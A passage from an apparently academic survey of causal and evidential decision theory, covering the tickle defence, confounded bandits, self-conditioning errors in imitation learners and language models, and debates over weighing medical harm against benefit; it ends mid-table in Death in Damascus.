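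Lewis allowed an exception to the Principal Principle for this sort of advance information, so he should tell you to set the chances aside and bet on tails. Price then adds the option of not betting. The information now gives a probability conditional on your act of betting, and Lewis's CDT forbids weighting dependency hypotheses by such probabilities. If the only other probability available is one half, the theory recommends heads. But the option of turning down a free bet shouldn't change which bet is better.

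The philosopher Ned Hall proposed treating chance as an expert on what to believe given one's evidence, so that chance and reasonable belief could never conflict. Price extends the idea to causation. On his account, B depends causally on A if an expert agent deciding whether to bring about A would regard A as evidence about B. What causes what then depends partly on the agent's epistemic position. In Newcomb's problem, if your choice is evidence about the contents of the opaque box from your point of view, then the contents depend causally on your choice, and CDT itself recommends taking one box.

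Susan seems to be a counterexample, since nobody thinks she can get rid of a gene by not smoking. Price answers that when she deliberates properly, her choice is not evidence about the gene, so it does not follow that the gene depends on her choice. Whether this is right depends on how much she can learn from her own inclinations, which the next section discusses.

Price's proposal would end the dispute between EDT and CDT, but largely by defining causal dependence as evidential dependence. It implies that putting a sticker on your own present causes Santa to have put the toy in it. Gallow assumes that this is false, and Stern notes that few if any causal decision theorists would accept it.

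On Gallow's account, you hold the result of the toss fixed and use your current probability for it. Tails is the better bet if your probability for tails is above two thirds. That probability is 0.99 if you are certain you will bet. If you are unsure, it lies between 0.5 and 0.99, and it passes two thirds once you are about 34% confident that you will bet. Someone offered free money should be much more confident than that, so CDT recommends tails with or without the extra option. Lewis's formula gives a different answer only if we take the probabilities from the chances.

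### A constraint on the chances of choices

Stern's *The Chances of Choices* returns to Meek and Glymour's idea that an agent can get CDT's verdicts by conditioning on her own intervention. Foreknowledge was one obstacle to this, and uncertainty about the model, as with the two meteorologists, was the other. Stern proposes to remove both with one constraint, Chance Indifference, on which a choice is genuine only if every option has the same objective chance. The reasoning is that if the chances already favoured one option, the choice would not be entirely the agent's own.

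With two hypotheses, the unwanted correlation vanished if the act was equally probable under both. To show that this holds for any number of hypotheses, let P₁ to Pₙ be the probability distributions the agent considers possible, with weights α₁ to αₙ, and let Q be their weighted average. Let X be her intervention to smoke, and let Y be anything X does not influence.

1. In each distribution X and Y are independent, by the causal Markov condition, so Pᵢ(X and Y) = Pᵢ(X) × Pᵢ(Y).
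2. By the constraint, Pᵢ(X) is the same number c in every distribution. With two options, c is one half.
3. Q(X and Y) is therefore the sum of αᵢ × c × Pᵢ(Y), which is c × Q(Y).
4. Q(X) is also c, so Q(X and Y) = Q(X) × Q(Y), and X and Y are independent in her own beliefs.

If both hypotheses in Schwarz's example gave intervening to smoke a chance of 0.5, the agent could condition on her intervention and get the same values as from Stern's earlier formula, which used prior weights. The two methods agree whenever every model gives her act the same chance, because by Bayes' theorem, conditioning on the act then leaves the models' weights unchanged.

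A weaker constraint, Chance Transparency, would be enough for this proof. It requires only that the agent be certain of each option's chance, even if the chances are unequal. But Chance Transparency does not help with foreknowledge. An agent who is certain of a single distribution can condition it on the oracle's news and still be certain of a single distribution that contains spurious correlations.

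Stern makes chances relative to the agent's evidence, and argues that Chance Indifference then does help. Suppose a pregnant woman starts with an equal chance of smoking and abstaining. If she learns that her baby will be underweight, the chance that she smokes rises above one half, so her choice is no longer genuine if it is one of the causes of the baby's weight. While she deliberates, she should therefore consider only possibilities in which the baby is underweight for reasons unrelated to her choice. She then has no reason to smoke, which agrees with the advice from Stern's repair.

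However, hardly any real choices seem to satisfy the constraint. People's habits, upbringings and personalities make some options far more likely than others. Someone who has smoked daily for twenty years is more likely to light the next cigarette than to refuse it, but on Stern's approach she would have to choose as if the two were equally likely. The constraint also depends on how we count options. Abstaining must have a chance of one half if her options are to smoke or abstain, but one third if they are to smoke a pipe, smoke a cigarette or abstain.

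Stern accepts that the constraint may be naive, and says that its failure could start an argument against CDT's recommendations from within the interventionist approach. That argument would be a problem only for those who want to reach the recommendations by conditioning. Causal decision theorists who weight their models by prior probabilities, as Stern's earlier theory did, can allow the chances of their choices to take any value, at least when no oracle is involved.

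## The agent's own inclinations and past acts as evidence

Even without an oracle, Susan can learn something about her genes before she decides whether to smoke. If the gene leads people to smoke by making them crave tobacco, noticing a craving gives her evidence that she has the gene.

### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who notices her own inclinations will do what CDT recommends. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after an imaginary tickle that people feel when the hidden cause is present. Ellery Eells gave a prominent version of it in 1982, and Huw Price gave another in 1986.

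Suppose the gene influences smoking only through the craving, which 90% of people with the gene have and 10% of people without it. Among people with the craving 87.5% smoke, and among people without it 12.5% do. The smoking rates are then 80% with the gene and 20% without it, as before. Conditioning gives Susan these expected utilities:

| What she knows | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the craving | 5 − 41 = −36 | −14 |
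| She has the craving | 5 − 45.5 = −40.5 | −45.5 |
| She does not have the craving | 5 − 9.5 = −4.5 | −9.5 |

The craving is bad news, because it raises her probability of having the gene from 0.5 to 0.9. But once she knows about the craving, she would learn nothing more about the gene from smoking. In the usual terminology, the craving screens off the act from the gene. Smoking is then better than abstaining by 5, the same margin that intervening gives.

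The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor bases the forecast on an inclination that the agent can feel, an EDT agent who has felt it should take both boxes. So the defence doesn't help people who favour EDT for recommending one box. Huttegger (2023) says in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that EDT's defenders must then either argue for taking one box or try to bring causal considerations into their theory.

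People do not always feel anything when a hidden cause is at work, so Eells relied on the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, later called a metatickle. He assumed that a common cause makes a rational person perform an act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows what she believes and wants, she learns nothing more about the cause from her act.

The defence fails if the cause also affects the act in some other way. Suppose the gene also weakens willpower, so that 95% of people with both the gene and the craving smoke, but only half of those with the craving but not the gene do. If Susan has the craving, her probability of having the gene is 0.94 if she smokes and 0.47 if she abstains. Smoking is then worth about −42.5 and abstaining about −26.3, so under EDT she should again abstain. Price's reply that Susan's choice is not evidence about the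 gene when she deliberates properly therefore depends on how the gene works. Stern mentions a similar version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor considers both the agent's inclination and whether she will act on it.

Huttegger thinks the largest gap is in the account of deliberation given by Eells and by Richard Jeffrey, who defended a similar view. Jeffrey held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, but left it unclear how she arrives at them. Brian Skyrms showed that, even if we grant their assumptions, deliberation does not reliably bring EDT into line with CDT. Huttegger drops one assumption that all three shared and finds more agreement between the two theories. They then conflict only for an agent who does not expect to be fully effective. Susan might be such an agent if she doubts her willpower.

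*Egan and Agents* proposes a repair to EDT that does not require the agent to feel a tickle. When her act is correlated with something it does not influence, she uses fictive conditional probabilities in EDT's formula, giving that thing the same probability whichever act she considers. This gives the same answer as causal decision theory, but the probabilities no longer match what she would believe on learning that she had performed the act.

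### Choosing against an inclination

A CDT agent in Susan's position doesn't need to notice the craving, since smoking is better by 5 whether she has it or not. An inclination matters more when the hidden cause affects which act is better. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl invented such a case in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015).

A casino has two models of slot machine, M1 and M2. Its researchers have found that two factors together predict which one a gambler will play: whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. Each factor is present half the time, independently of the other, and gamblers do not know that either affects them. The machines can detect both factors and adjust the chance of winning:

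| | Machine the gambler is drawn to | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, not blinking | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Someone watching the casino floor will see people win 15% of the time on each machine. For M1, this is the average of 0.10 and 0.20. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so state inspectors test them by assigning gamblers to machines at random. Each machine then pays out 30% of the time, the average of its whole column. The casino passes the inspection even though its ordinary customers win half as often as the law requires.

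Neither set of figures gives a gambler any reason to prefer one machine over another. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl also tested several standard learning algorithms, which look for the machine with the best average payout, and none did better than choosing at random.

But a gambler who takes her own inclination into account can do much better. If she feels drawn to M1, she is in the first or last row of the table, where M2 pays out with probability 0.50 or 0.40. If she feels drawn to M2, she is in one of the middle rows, where M1 pays out with those probabilities. By always playing the machine she isn't drawn to, she wins 45% of the time, without needing to know what the hidden factors are.

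Let x be the act she is inclined to perform and x′ the act she is considering. With u again standing for a setting of the exogenous variables, and Yₓ′(u) for the result of x′ in that setting, the quantity she needs is

E[Yₓ′ | X = x] = sum over u of P(u | X = x) × Yₓ′(u)

This is the three-step counterfactual procedure, with an inclination as the evidence instead of a completed act and its outcome. Under what Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call the regret decision criterion, the agent chooses the x′ with the highest value. Each value is an average over everyone with the same inclination, so it does not show whether a particular gambler who lost would have won on the other machine.

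With only two machines, we can calculate it from the two sets of figures that looked so unhelpful. Half of all gamblers are drawn to each machine. The 30% that M2 pays in the trial is therefore the average of what it pays people who are drawn to it, which is 15%, and what it pays people who are drawn to M1:

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × E[Y_M2 | X = M1]

The unknown must be 0.45. With three or more machines, each such equation has at least two unknowns. In that case, experimenters can stop people just before they play, record which machine they were going to choose, and assign them one at random.

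The casino is not a counterexample to CDT. A gambler's inclination is not an effect of her later choice, so CDT already requires her to take it into account, like any other evidence she has before acting. The algorithms did badly because they were not given this evidence. EDT makes the same recommendation as CDT if her inclination screens off her final choice from the hidden factors.

The rule works only for the inclination that the hidden factors produced. Suppose she feels drawn to M1, remembers the rule and forms the intention to play M2. If she then applies the rule to her new intention, she will go back to M1 and win 15% of the time.

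The method also has practical limits. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) notes that in medicine it is often impossible or unethical to overrule what a patient or doctor has decided. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, note more generally that a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined even if no experiment can realise it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that the method is unlikely to be much use to a program examining its own intentions. The program's interface defines its possible inputs, so the causes of its decisions are unlikely to be hidden from a learner with access to that interface, whereas a gambler may not know what causes his own decisions.

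### Policies that take an intention as input

The method is more natural when a person has the inclination and a machine makes the final decision. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to a series of decisions. Reinforcement learning studies how agents can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An ordinary policy chooses an act in each period based on the current state of the environment, while a counterfactual policy also uses the act that someone intended.

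Let s be the state, x the intended act and x′ the act performed. The long-run value of performing x′ is

Q(s, x, x′) = R(s, x, x′) + γ × (expected value of the best Q available in the next period)

where R is the expected immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the next period relative to this one. The expectation covers both the next state and the next intention. In every period, the best policy chooses the x′ with the highest Q.

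In their example, a shop manager decides in each period whether to restock, and a hidden factor influences both the decision and the reward. Whatever the stock level, the expected reward is 0.1 if the system does what the manager intended and 0.9 if it does the opposite, so the system should always go against the manager. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, this policy has an expected total reward of 9, compared with 1 for always following the manager. A fully automatic system that looked only at the stock level would get less than 9. A manager this bad is unlikely, but the example shows that someone who is reliably wrong is as informative as someone who is reliably right.

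The best counterfactual policy cannot do worse than the best ordinary one, because it can ignore the intention. The two do equally well if no unobserved factor influences both the intended act and the outcome of the act performed, because the intention is then independent of what each act would bring about. Even when there is such a factor, knowing the intention may not improve the choice. Susan's craving, for example, changes her expected utility a lot but does not change the ranking of her options.

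An agent can also learn a counterfactual policy without knowing the model, by keeping separate records for each intention. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that for one such algorithm the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √(T log T), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In the casino, an algorithm that ignores intentions averages 0.15 fewer wins per game than the best policy, however long it plays. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this constant loss per game as linear regret.

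### Mistaking one's own act for evidence

The gambler's inclination is evidence because hidden factors helped to produce it. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat an act as evidence of factors that did not influence it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens in programs that act by predicting what an expert would do.

In the smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The program learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. It then has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. Because the expert opened each box half the time, the program picks one at random, say box 1. If it conditions on "box 1 was chosen", it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, since the expert was never wrong. It would have been just as certain about box 2.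 If it instead treats its choice as an intervention, the probability that it has found the prize stays at one half.

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the program's act and o what it observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

with the act as an observation: P(θ | a, o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

with the act as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

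The second rule leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would perform the act if θ were true. The program still learns from the results of its act, but not from having performed it.

The mistake can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues consider a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the program pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

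| | Probability that arm 3 is best | Probability for each other arm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After, with the pull as an observation | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| After, with the pull as an intervention | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A loss on arm 3 should divide the odds that it is the best arm by three. But the program also treats the pull itself as evidence for arm 3, which multiplies those odds by six, so each loss doubles them. After five losses in a row on arm 3, the program would assign a probability of 89% to that arm being the best, when the right figure is about 0.1%.

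Ortega and colleagues ran each rule three times for twenty rounds. When the agent treated its acts as observations, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. One of them pulled arm 3 in 19 of its 20 rounds, although it won only five times. When the agent treated its acts as interventions, all three runs tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains their results.

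The error is to interpret the program's act using the expert's habits. The expert knew which arm was best, but the program lacked that information, so given its observations so far, it was equally likely to pull arm 3 whichever arm was best. If we replace P(a | θ) with that constant probability, it cancels, and ordinary conditioning gives the second rule. The direction of the causal arrows also matters, because if opening a box determined where the prize was, the program would be right to expect a prize in whichever box it opened.

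### The same error in language models and imitation

Ortega and colleagues apply this to language models, which learn to predict text written by people and then generate their own. They imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it and the assistant repeats the correction, but when the customer asks again, it answers "cheeseburgers". People who write that an item is on the menu usually know the menu, so a model that has only guessed may then treat its own statement as evidence. The effect should be small when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear.

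Their remedy is to let the program act during training, have an expert say what they would have done at that point, and use the answer to correct the program's prediction while the episode continues from the program's own act. This requires an expert who is present and knows the hidden facts. Recordings are generally not enough, because once the program departs from what the expert did, the recording cannot show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the same act as the program's may come from a situation with different hidden facts.

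Later work on imitation tries to relax these requirements. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that several methods for learning an interventional policy need an interactive expert or a simulator. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) considers hidden variables that the expert only partly knows, that change over time, and that affect both the expert's actions and the environment's response.

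Experiments with newer language models have found something similar. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models performing a long series of simple steps make more errors when their earlier errors are still in their context, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Asking the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem, but showing them only their most recent turns helped a great deal. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the effect as independent of model size and absent in "thinking mode", where a model reasons before it answers. The models may be conditioning on their mistakes and predicting how error-filled work would continue, as Ortega and colleagues' account suggests, but there may be other explanations.

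An agent that treats its acts as interventions can still have false beliefs about their effects. *Unintended Consequences* describes the Aitions, an imaginary people who pray every morning and take each sunrise as confirmation of their model of the world. They update correctly on what they see, but they would need to skip a prayer to discover their mistake. If they think the sunrise depends on prayer, they have a strong reason not to skip one.

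### When one's own act really is evidence

An agent's act can still be good evidence about other agents who think in the same way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own acts along with everything else. Such an agent might play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. The agent expects its copy to act as it does, so it reasons as EDT recommends and cooperates.

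This differs from the program's mistake with the boxes. The program's choice had no connection with where the prize was, whereas the two copies choose alike because they run the same procedure. The factor P(a | θ) therefore differs between hypotheses about the other player, and leaving it out would discard information. A CDT agent can accept this as a matter of prediction. After defecting, it should expect that its copy has defected too. It disagrees with Meulemans and colleagues only about whether to count that correlation when choosing.

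## Average differences and differences in the particular case

An interventional probability is an average over cases that the agent can't tell apart. In Ted's example, the same cancer rates fitted very different mixtures of people whom asbestos would harm and people it would not. Ted's question came up after the event, but some researchers think the mixture should also matter beforehand, when a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient.

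### One trial, many possible drugs

Suppose 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 40% recover without it. Two quite different drugs would produce these figures.

| Patients who would recover | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| only if treated (helped) | 20% | 60% |
| only if untreated (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| either way | 40% | 0% |
| neither way | 40% | 0% |

Treated patients recover if they belong to the first or third row, so 60% of them recover with either drug. Untreated patients recover if they belong to the second or third row, so 40% of them recover. Many other mixtures would give the same recovery rates. If the drug harms a share h of patients, it must help a share 0.2 + h, and h can be anything from 0 to 0.4.

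A randomised trial of the whole group can't distinguish these drugs, because we observe only one of each patient's two responses. The trial yields two figures, 60% and 40%, and a larger trial would only make them more precise. Treating each patient once with the drug and once without would help if people's responses stayed the same over time, but not if the outcome is death. A trial could also distinguish the drugs if it recorded a feature, such as a genetic marker, that identified the patients whom drug B harms, though the figures for the whole group would still be 60% and 40%.

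Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, point out that a common medical statistic, the "number needed to treat", does not account for this. It is meant to be the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad outcome. Doctors calculate it as one divided by the average gain, which here is 1/0.2 = 5. That is correct for drug A. But drug B prevents a bad outcome in 60% of the patients who take it, so the correct number is less than two, although the drug also causes bad outcomes in others.

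### Whether harm should count separately

Mueller and Pearl argue that doctors and patients should consider the probability of benefit and the probability of harm, not only the difference between them. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might affect nobody's survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieves pain, Mueller and Pearl think everyone would want it in the first case, whereas in the second it would scare off people with mild pain and attract people desperate enough to risk death for a chance of a cure.

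It is not obvious that the patients should react this way. A patient who doesn't know how she would respond has a 90% chance of surviving whether she takes the first drug, the second or neither. If she cares only about survival and pain, she should take whichever drug she is offered. She has a reason to hesitate over the second only if she minds dying from a drug more than dying from her disease.

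Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". They hold that a doctor should compare the patient's chances of recovery with and without treatment, given everything known about the patient, and choose the option with the higher chance. Nobody has observed how the patient would respond to each option, so they think the doctor should average over the possible responses. For both drug A and drug B, the averages are 60% with treatment and 40% without. Over many patients, this rule produces more recoveries than any other rule that uses the same information, so fewer patients will recover if a doctor who counts harm separately ever decides differently.

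The best case for the other side is that some people do value more than the number of recoveries. "Do no harm" is an old maxim in medicine, and a doctor who follows it may think it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) treats Dawid and Senn's rule as a special case of a more general one. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, state the general rule as

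treat if P(benefit) > (1 + λ) × P(harm)

where λ, which is zero or more, measures the doctor's aversion to causing harm. Benefit minus harm equals the average gain, so the rule amounts to treating if λ × P(harm) is less than the average gain. With λ = 0, this is Dawid and Senn's rule. With λ = 2, the doctor should use drug A but not drug B, because 2 × 0.4 is more than 0.2.

The disagreement is therefore about values, and causal decision theory doesn't settle it. Lewis's formula gave the same result as the interventional average only for an agent who cares about nothing except the act and the outcome. A harm-averse doctor also cares about what would have happened otherwise. She can still use Lewis's formula, with the four rows of the table as dependency hypotheses, because V(x, K) can be lower when the drug causes the harm. She can't use the interventional formula, because V(x, y) doesn't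 depend on the outcome that didn't happen.

She still needs a reason to put the 40 patients in a hundred whom drug B would harm ahead of the 60 it would help. She might say that she is responsible for what her drug does but not for what the disease does. As Watson and Beckers report, critics object that this makes withholding treatment the default. If treatment were the default, withholding drug B would count as harming the 60, and the same aversion to harm would be a reason to use it.

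### What free choices add

Mueller and Pearl also show that doctors can learn about benefit and harm by combining a trial with a survey of patients who chose for themselves. Suppose that 60% of patients choose to take our drug, and that everyone recovers, including those who don't take it. These results rule out drug A, since 40% of its patients would not recover either way. They match drug B if patients know what is good for them. The survey helps because people's choices are related to how they would respond to the drug. If patients chose by tossing a coin, the survey would add nothing to the trial.

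Mueller and Pearl's main example has less extreme figures. In a trial, 49% of patients of each sex recover with a drug and 21% without it. When people choose freely, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among men, 70% of those who take it recover, and so do 70% of those who avoid it. Among women, 27% of those who take it recover, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

Dawid and Senn reconstruct the calculation by treating what a patient would choose as a feature of the patient, much like the gambler's inclination in the casino. The calculation for men follows.

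1. Men who avoid the drug and recover make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. In the trial, only 21% recover without the drug, so these men account for all of them. Men who would choose the drug therefore never recover without it.
2. Men who choose the drug and recover make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. That accounts for everyone who recovers with the drug in the trial, so men who would avoid it never recover with it.
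3. The drug therefore helps 49% of men and harms 21%.

The same steps for women complete the table.

| | Share of that sex | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose it | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose it | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The drug helps 28% of women and harms none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women can take it without hesitation, while men face a real decision.

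If the doctor knows what a man would choose, then on either approach she should give him the drug if he would choose it and withhold it if he wouldn't, and 70% of men will recover. Sarvet and Stensrud compared definitions of harm like these in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023). In their *Rejoinder* (2024) to Mueller and Pearl, they prove more generally that the combined data establish that a drug harms someone if and only if they also establish that its average effect is harmful among people who would choose it or among people who would avoid it. Mueller and Pearl needed information about patients' choices, which the overall average leaves out, to find harm that the average did not show.

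The approaches still conflict over a man whose preference the doctor doesn't know. Dawid and Senn would treat him, and 49% of such men would recover. A doctor with λ = 2 would refuse to treat him because 49% is less than three times 21%. Only 21% of such men would then recover. Losing 28 recoveries in every hundred men is hard to defend, especially as the doctor could usually ask the patient what he would prefer.

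The calculation also assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people. Dawid and Senn doubt that this is ever a safe assumption. They cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis patients, which had two parts with nearly identical protocols. Some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen, and others with ibuprofen. The two groups of patients differed in important ways at the start, and even those taking lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts. A trial and a survey are likely to differ more than the two parts of TARGET did.

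### Bounds, and outcomes that depend on luck

Data seldom determine the probability of harm exactly, as they do in the men's case. Dawid and Senn give an example with the same trial results but a different survey, in which the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 12%. They think this range leaves a doctor who wants to weigh harm against benefit no better off. Watson and Beckers reply that she doesn't need an exact figure. With an average gain of 28 points and λ = 2, she should treat if the probability of harm is below 14%, and the data show that it is at most 12%.

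Our original trial is less helpful. The average gain was only 20 points, and the results are consistent with treatment harming up to 40% of patients, so they justify treatment only if λ is below 0.5.

Watson and Beckers also consider outcomes that depend partly on luck, even after we take every cause into account. Suppose all patients are alike, and each has a 60% chance of recovery with the drug and a 40% chance without it. On their account, the result with the drug and the result without it are independent of each other. The drug helps a patient who would recover with it but not without it, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It "harms" a patient in the reverse case, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, even though it improves everyone's chances. By the same reasoning, a sugar pill that left everyone's chance at 40% would help 24% of patients and harm 24%.

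These figures depend on treating the two results as independent. We could instead suppose that a patient has the same luck in both situations, so that anyone who would recover without the drug would also recover with it. The drug would then help 20% of patients and harm nobody, although each patient's chance of recovery would still be 60% with the drug and 40% without it. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) makes this choice explicit with a framework in which a model must specify how much the actual and imagined situations have in common, from nothing to as much as possible.

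If luck plays a large part, that is a reason not to give harm much weight, because its probability then depends on an assumption that observing patients cannot test. Watson and Beckers suggest that a doctor could account for this by choosing λ based on how much "harm" an ineffective treatment would cause by luck alone. They also show that it helps to assume that the drug lowers nobody's chance of recovery, whatever their hidden condition. In one of their examples, the data alone allow a probability of harm of up to 16%. This assumption reduces the limit to 11.5%, which is low enough to justify treatment at λ = 2. For our trial, it halves the limit from 40% to 20%.

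The probability of harm also matters to someone who cares only about recoveries. Suppose they are deciding whether to fund research that might produce a test showing how each patient would respond to a drug. For drug A, the test would not increase recoveries, because treating everyone already saves everyone who can be saved. For drug B, it would raise the recovery rate from 60% to 100%. In general, a perfect test adds exactly the share of patients whom the drug harms, so the funder has a reason to estimate that share before deciding. Mueller and Pearl make a similar point about men, whose recovery rate would rise from 49% to 70% if doctors could identify those the drug would kill. But no test can deliver this gain if luck determines who recovers.

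### Expected utility with counterfactuals

Pearl later defined expected utility with a counterfactual in place of do(x):

sum over y of P(Yₓ = y) × V(x, y)

As before, Yₓ is the value the outcome would have if the act were x. If the agent has evidence e, the probability that Yₓ = y becomes P(Yₓ = y | e).

Wu defends this kind of definition in *Structural Decision Theory*, using a spinner that mixes different mechanisms. We can build such a case with drug B's figures. If the spinner stops in an area covering 60% of the dial, a lamp lights only if you press a button. If it stops in the other 40%, the lamp lights only if you don't press it. You have to decide whether to press without seeing where the spinner stopped.

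The probability that the lamp would light is 0.6 if you pressed and 0.4 if you didn't. The interventional probabilities are the same, because they average over the spinner's positions. So a spinner of this kind gives no reason to prefer one definition over the other. It would cause a mistake only if an agent used the mechanism from one area of the spinner and forgot the other.

The definitions can differ if the agent has evidence about an effect of her act, such as the oracle's news about Susan's lungs. Pearl's definition conditions first and then intervenes, whereas Hitchcock's rule does the reverse. Evidence from an earlier round need not make them differ. If you pressed the button, saw the lamp light and may now choose again with the spinner in the same position, you should press again on either definition, as long as your model includes the first round.

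An agent's utility can also depend on several possible outcomes at once, as a harm-averse doctor's does. Pearl's definition doesn't cover this case, because V(x, y) contains only one outcome. Koch and Imai (2025) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that trial data are enough to rank options by such a utility only if it is a sum with a separate term for each possible outcome, plus a part that is the same whatever the agent chooses.

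With only two options, any utility of this form ranks them the same way as some ordinary utility. Suppose a doctor dislikes treating patients who would have recovered anyway. Penalising her for each such treatment has the same effect on her choice as rewarding her for each patient who recovers untreated, and the reward can be defined without counterfactuals. The penalty for harm is different because it depends on both outcomes together. It applies only to a patient who would recover without the drug but not with it, and she generally can't learn from trial data how often that happens.

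With three options, a utility whose average can be estimated from trial data may still rank the options differently from any ordinary utility. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release an arrested person, release them under supervision, or detain them until their court date. Suppose the judge regrets detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released, and regrets supervising such a person less. Two people might be equally likely to offend under supervision, while only one would be likely to offend if released without it. An ordinary utility compares detention with supervision the same way for both people, but this judge will be more reluctant to detain the one who would probably have behaved well if released. A reward for release can't replace the regret, because it wouldn't affect the comparison between detention and supervision.

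Critics have also questioned whether such preferences are rational. Gelman and Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that they violate the standard axioms of expected utility, so that someone could lead the agent through a series of trades that cost her money and gain her nothing. Sawant and Stensrud argued in 2026 that they can be intransitive, so that an agent could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), a companion to Koch and Imai's paper, replies that these violations appear only if we describe outcomes too narrowly. If "recovered, but would have recovered anyway" counts as a different outcome from "recovered, thanks to the drug", the preferences satisfy the axioms. This shows that a harm-averse doctor can be consistent, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to share her aversion.

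### When choosing and afterwards

A good decision can still turn out to harm the person it was meant to help. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, gives an example with a doctor and a drug. Let T be 1 if the patient gets the drug and S be 1 if the patient ends up in good health:

S := ε × T + (1 − ε) × (1 − T)

The exogenous variable ε is 1 for 90% of patients, who will be well only if they get the drug. For the other 10% it is 0, and they will be well only if they don't. The doctor can't tell which kind of patient she has. The chance of good health is 90% with the drug and 10% without, so she prescribes it. The patient turns out to be one of the 10%.

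When the doctor chose, the expected difference was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 in favour of the drug. This is an average of the two differences the drug could make to a patient, 1 and −1, weighted by their probabilities, so it was not a prediction about this patient. In this case, the drug actually made a difference of −1. Beretta says the doctor nevertheless made the right decision, because it was the best one given what she knew at the time.

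In this model, the doctor can work out afterwards what would have happened without the drug. If a treated patient is in poor health, ε must be 0, so the patient would have been well without the drug. In our original trial, she often couldn't work this out, because the answer depends on the mixture of patients, as it did for Ted. If a treated patient didn't recover, the probability that they would have recovered without the drug is 0 for drug A and 1 for drug B. It is 0.4 if all patients are alike and the results with and without the drug are independent. Beretta adds that nobody can check such an answer directly.

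The doctor doesn't need the answer to treat her next patient. If the 90% and 10% figures are well established and the next patient looks just like the last one, she should prescribe the drug again. She should reconsider if she discovers that the new patient shares a feature that set the harmed patient apart, because she then needs the average for patients with that feature.

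## Choices that change the agent's estimate of the situation

A doctor learns nothing about her patient by deciding to prescribe a drug. But sometimes an agent who notices what she is going to choose learns something about the facts that determine which option is better. The interventional formula uses a probability for every state the act does not influence, and in these cases that probability changes as she deliberates.

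In Newcomb's problem, a change in the agent's estimate doesn't affect which act is better, because taking both boxes yields 1,000 more however likely the opaque box is to be full. In other cases, the ranking of the acts depends on the probability that is changing.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took their example from an old story, which *Death in Damascus* traces through a play by Somerset Maugham. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

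In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions. The man will die if and only if the book names the city he is in. Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time, and the man values living at 100 and dying at 0.

| What he expects to do | Probability that the book names Damascus | Value of staying in Damascus | Value of going to Aleppo |
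|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.9 | 10 | 90 |
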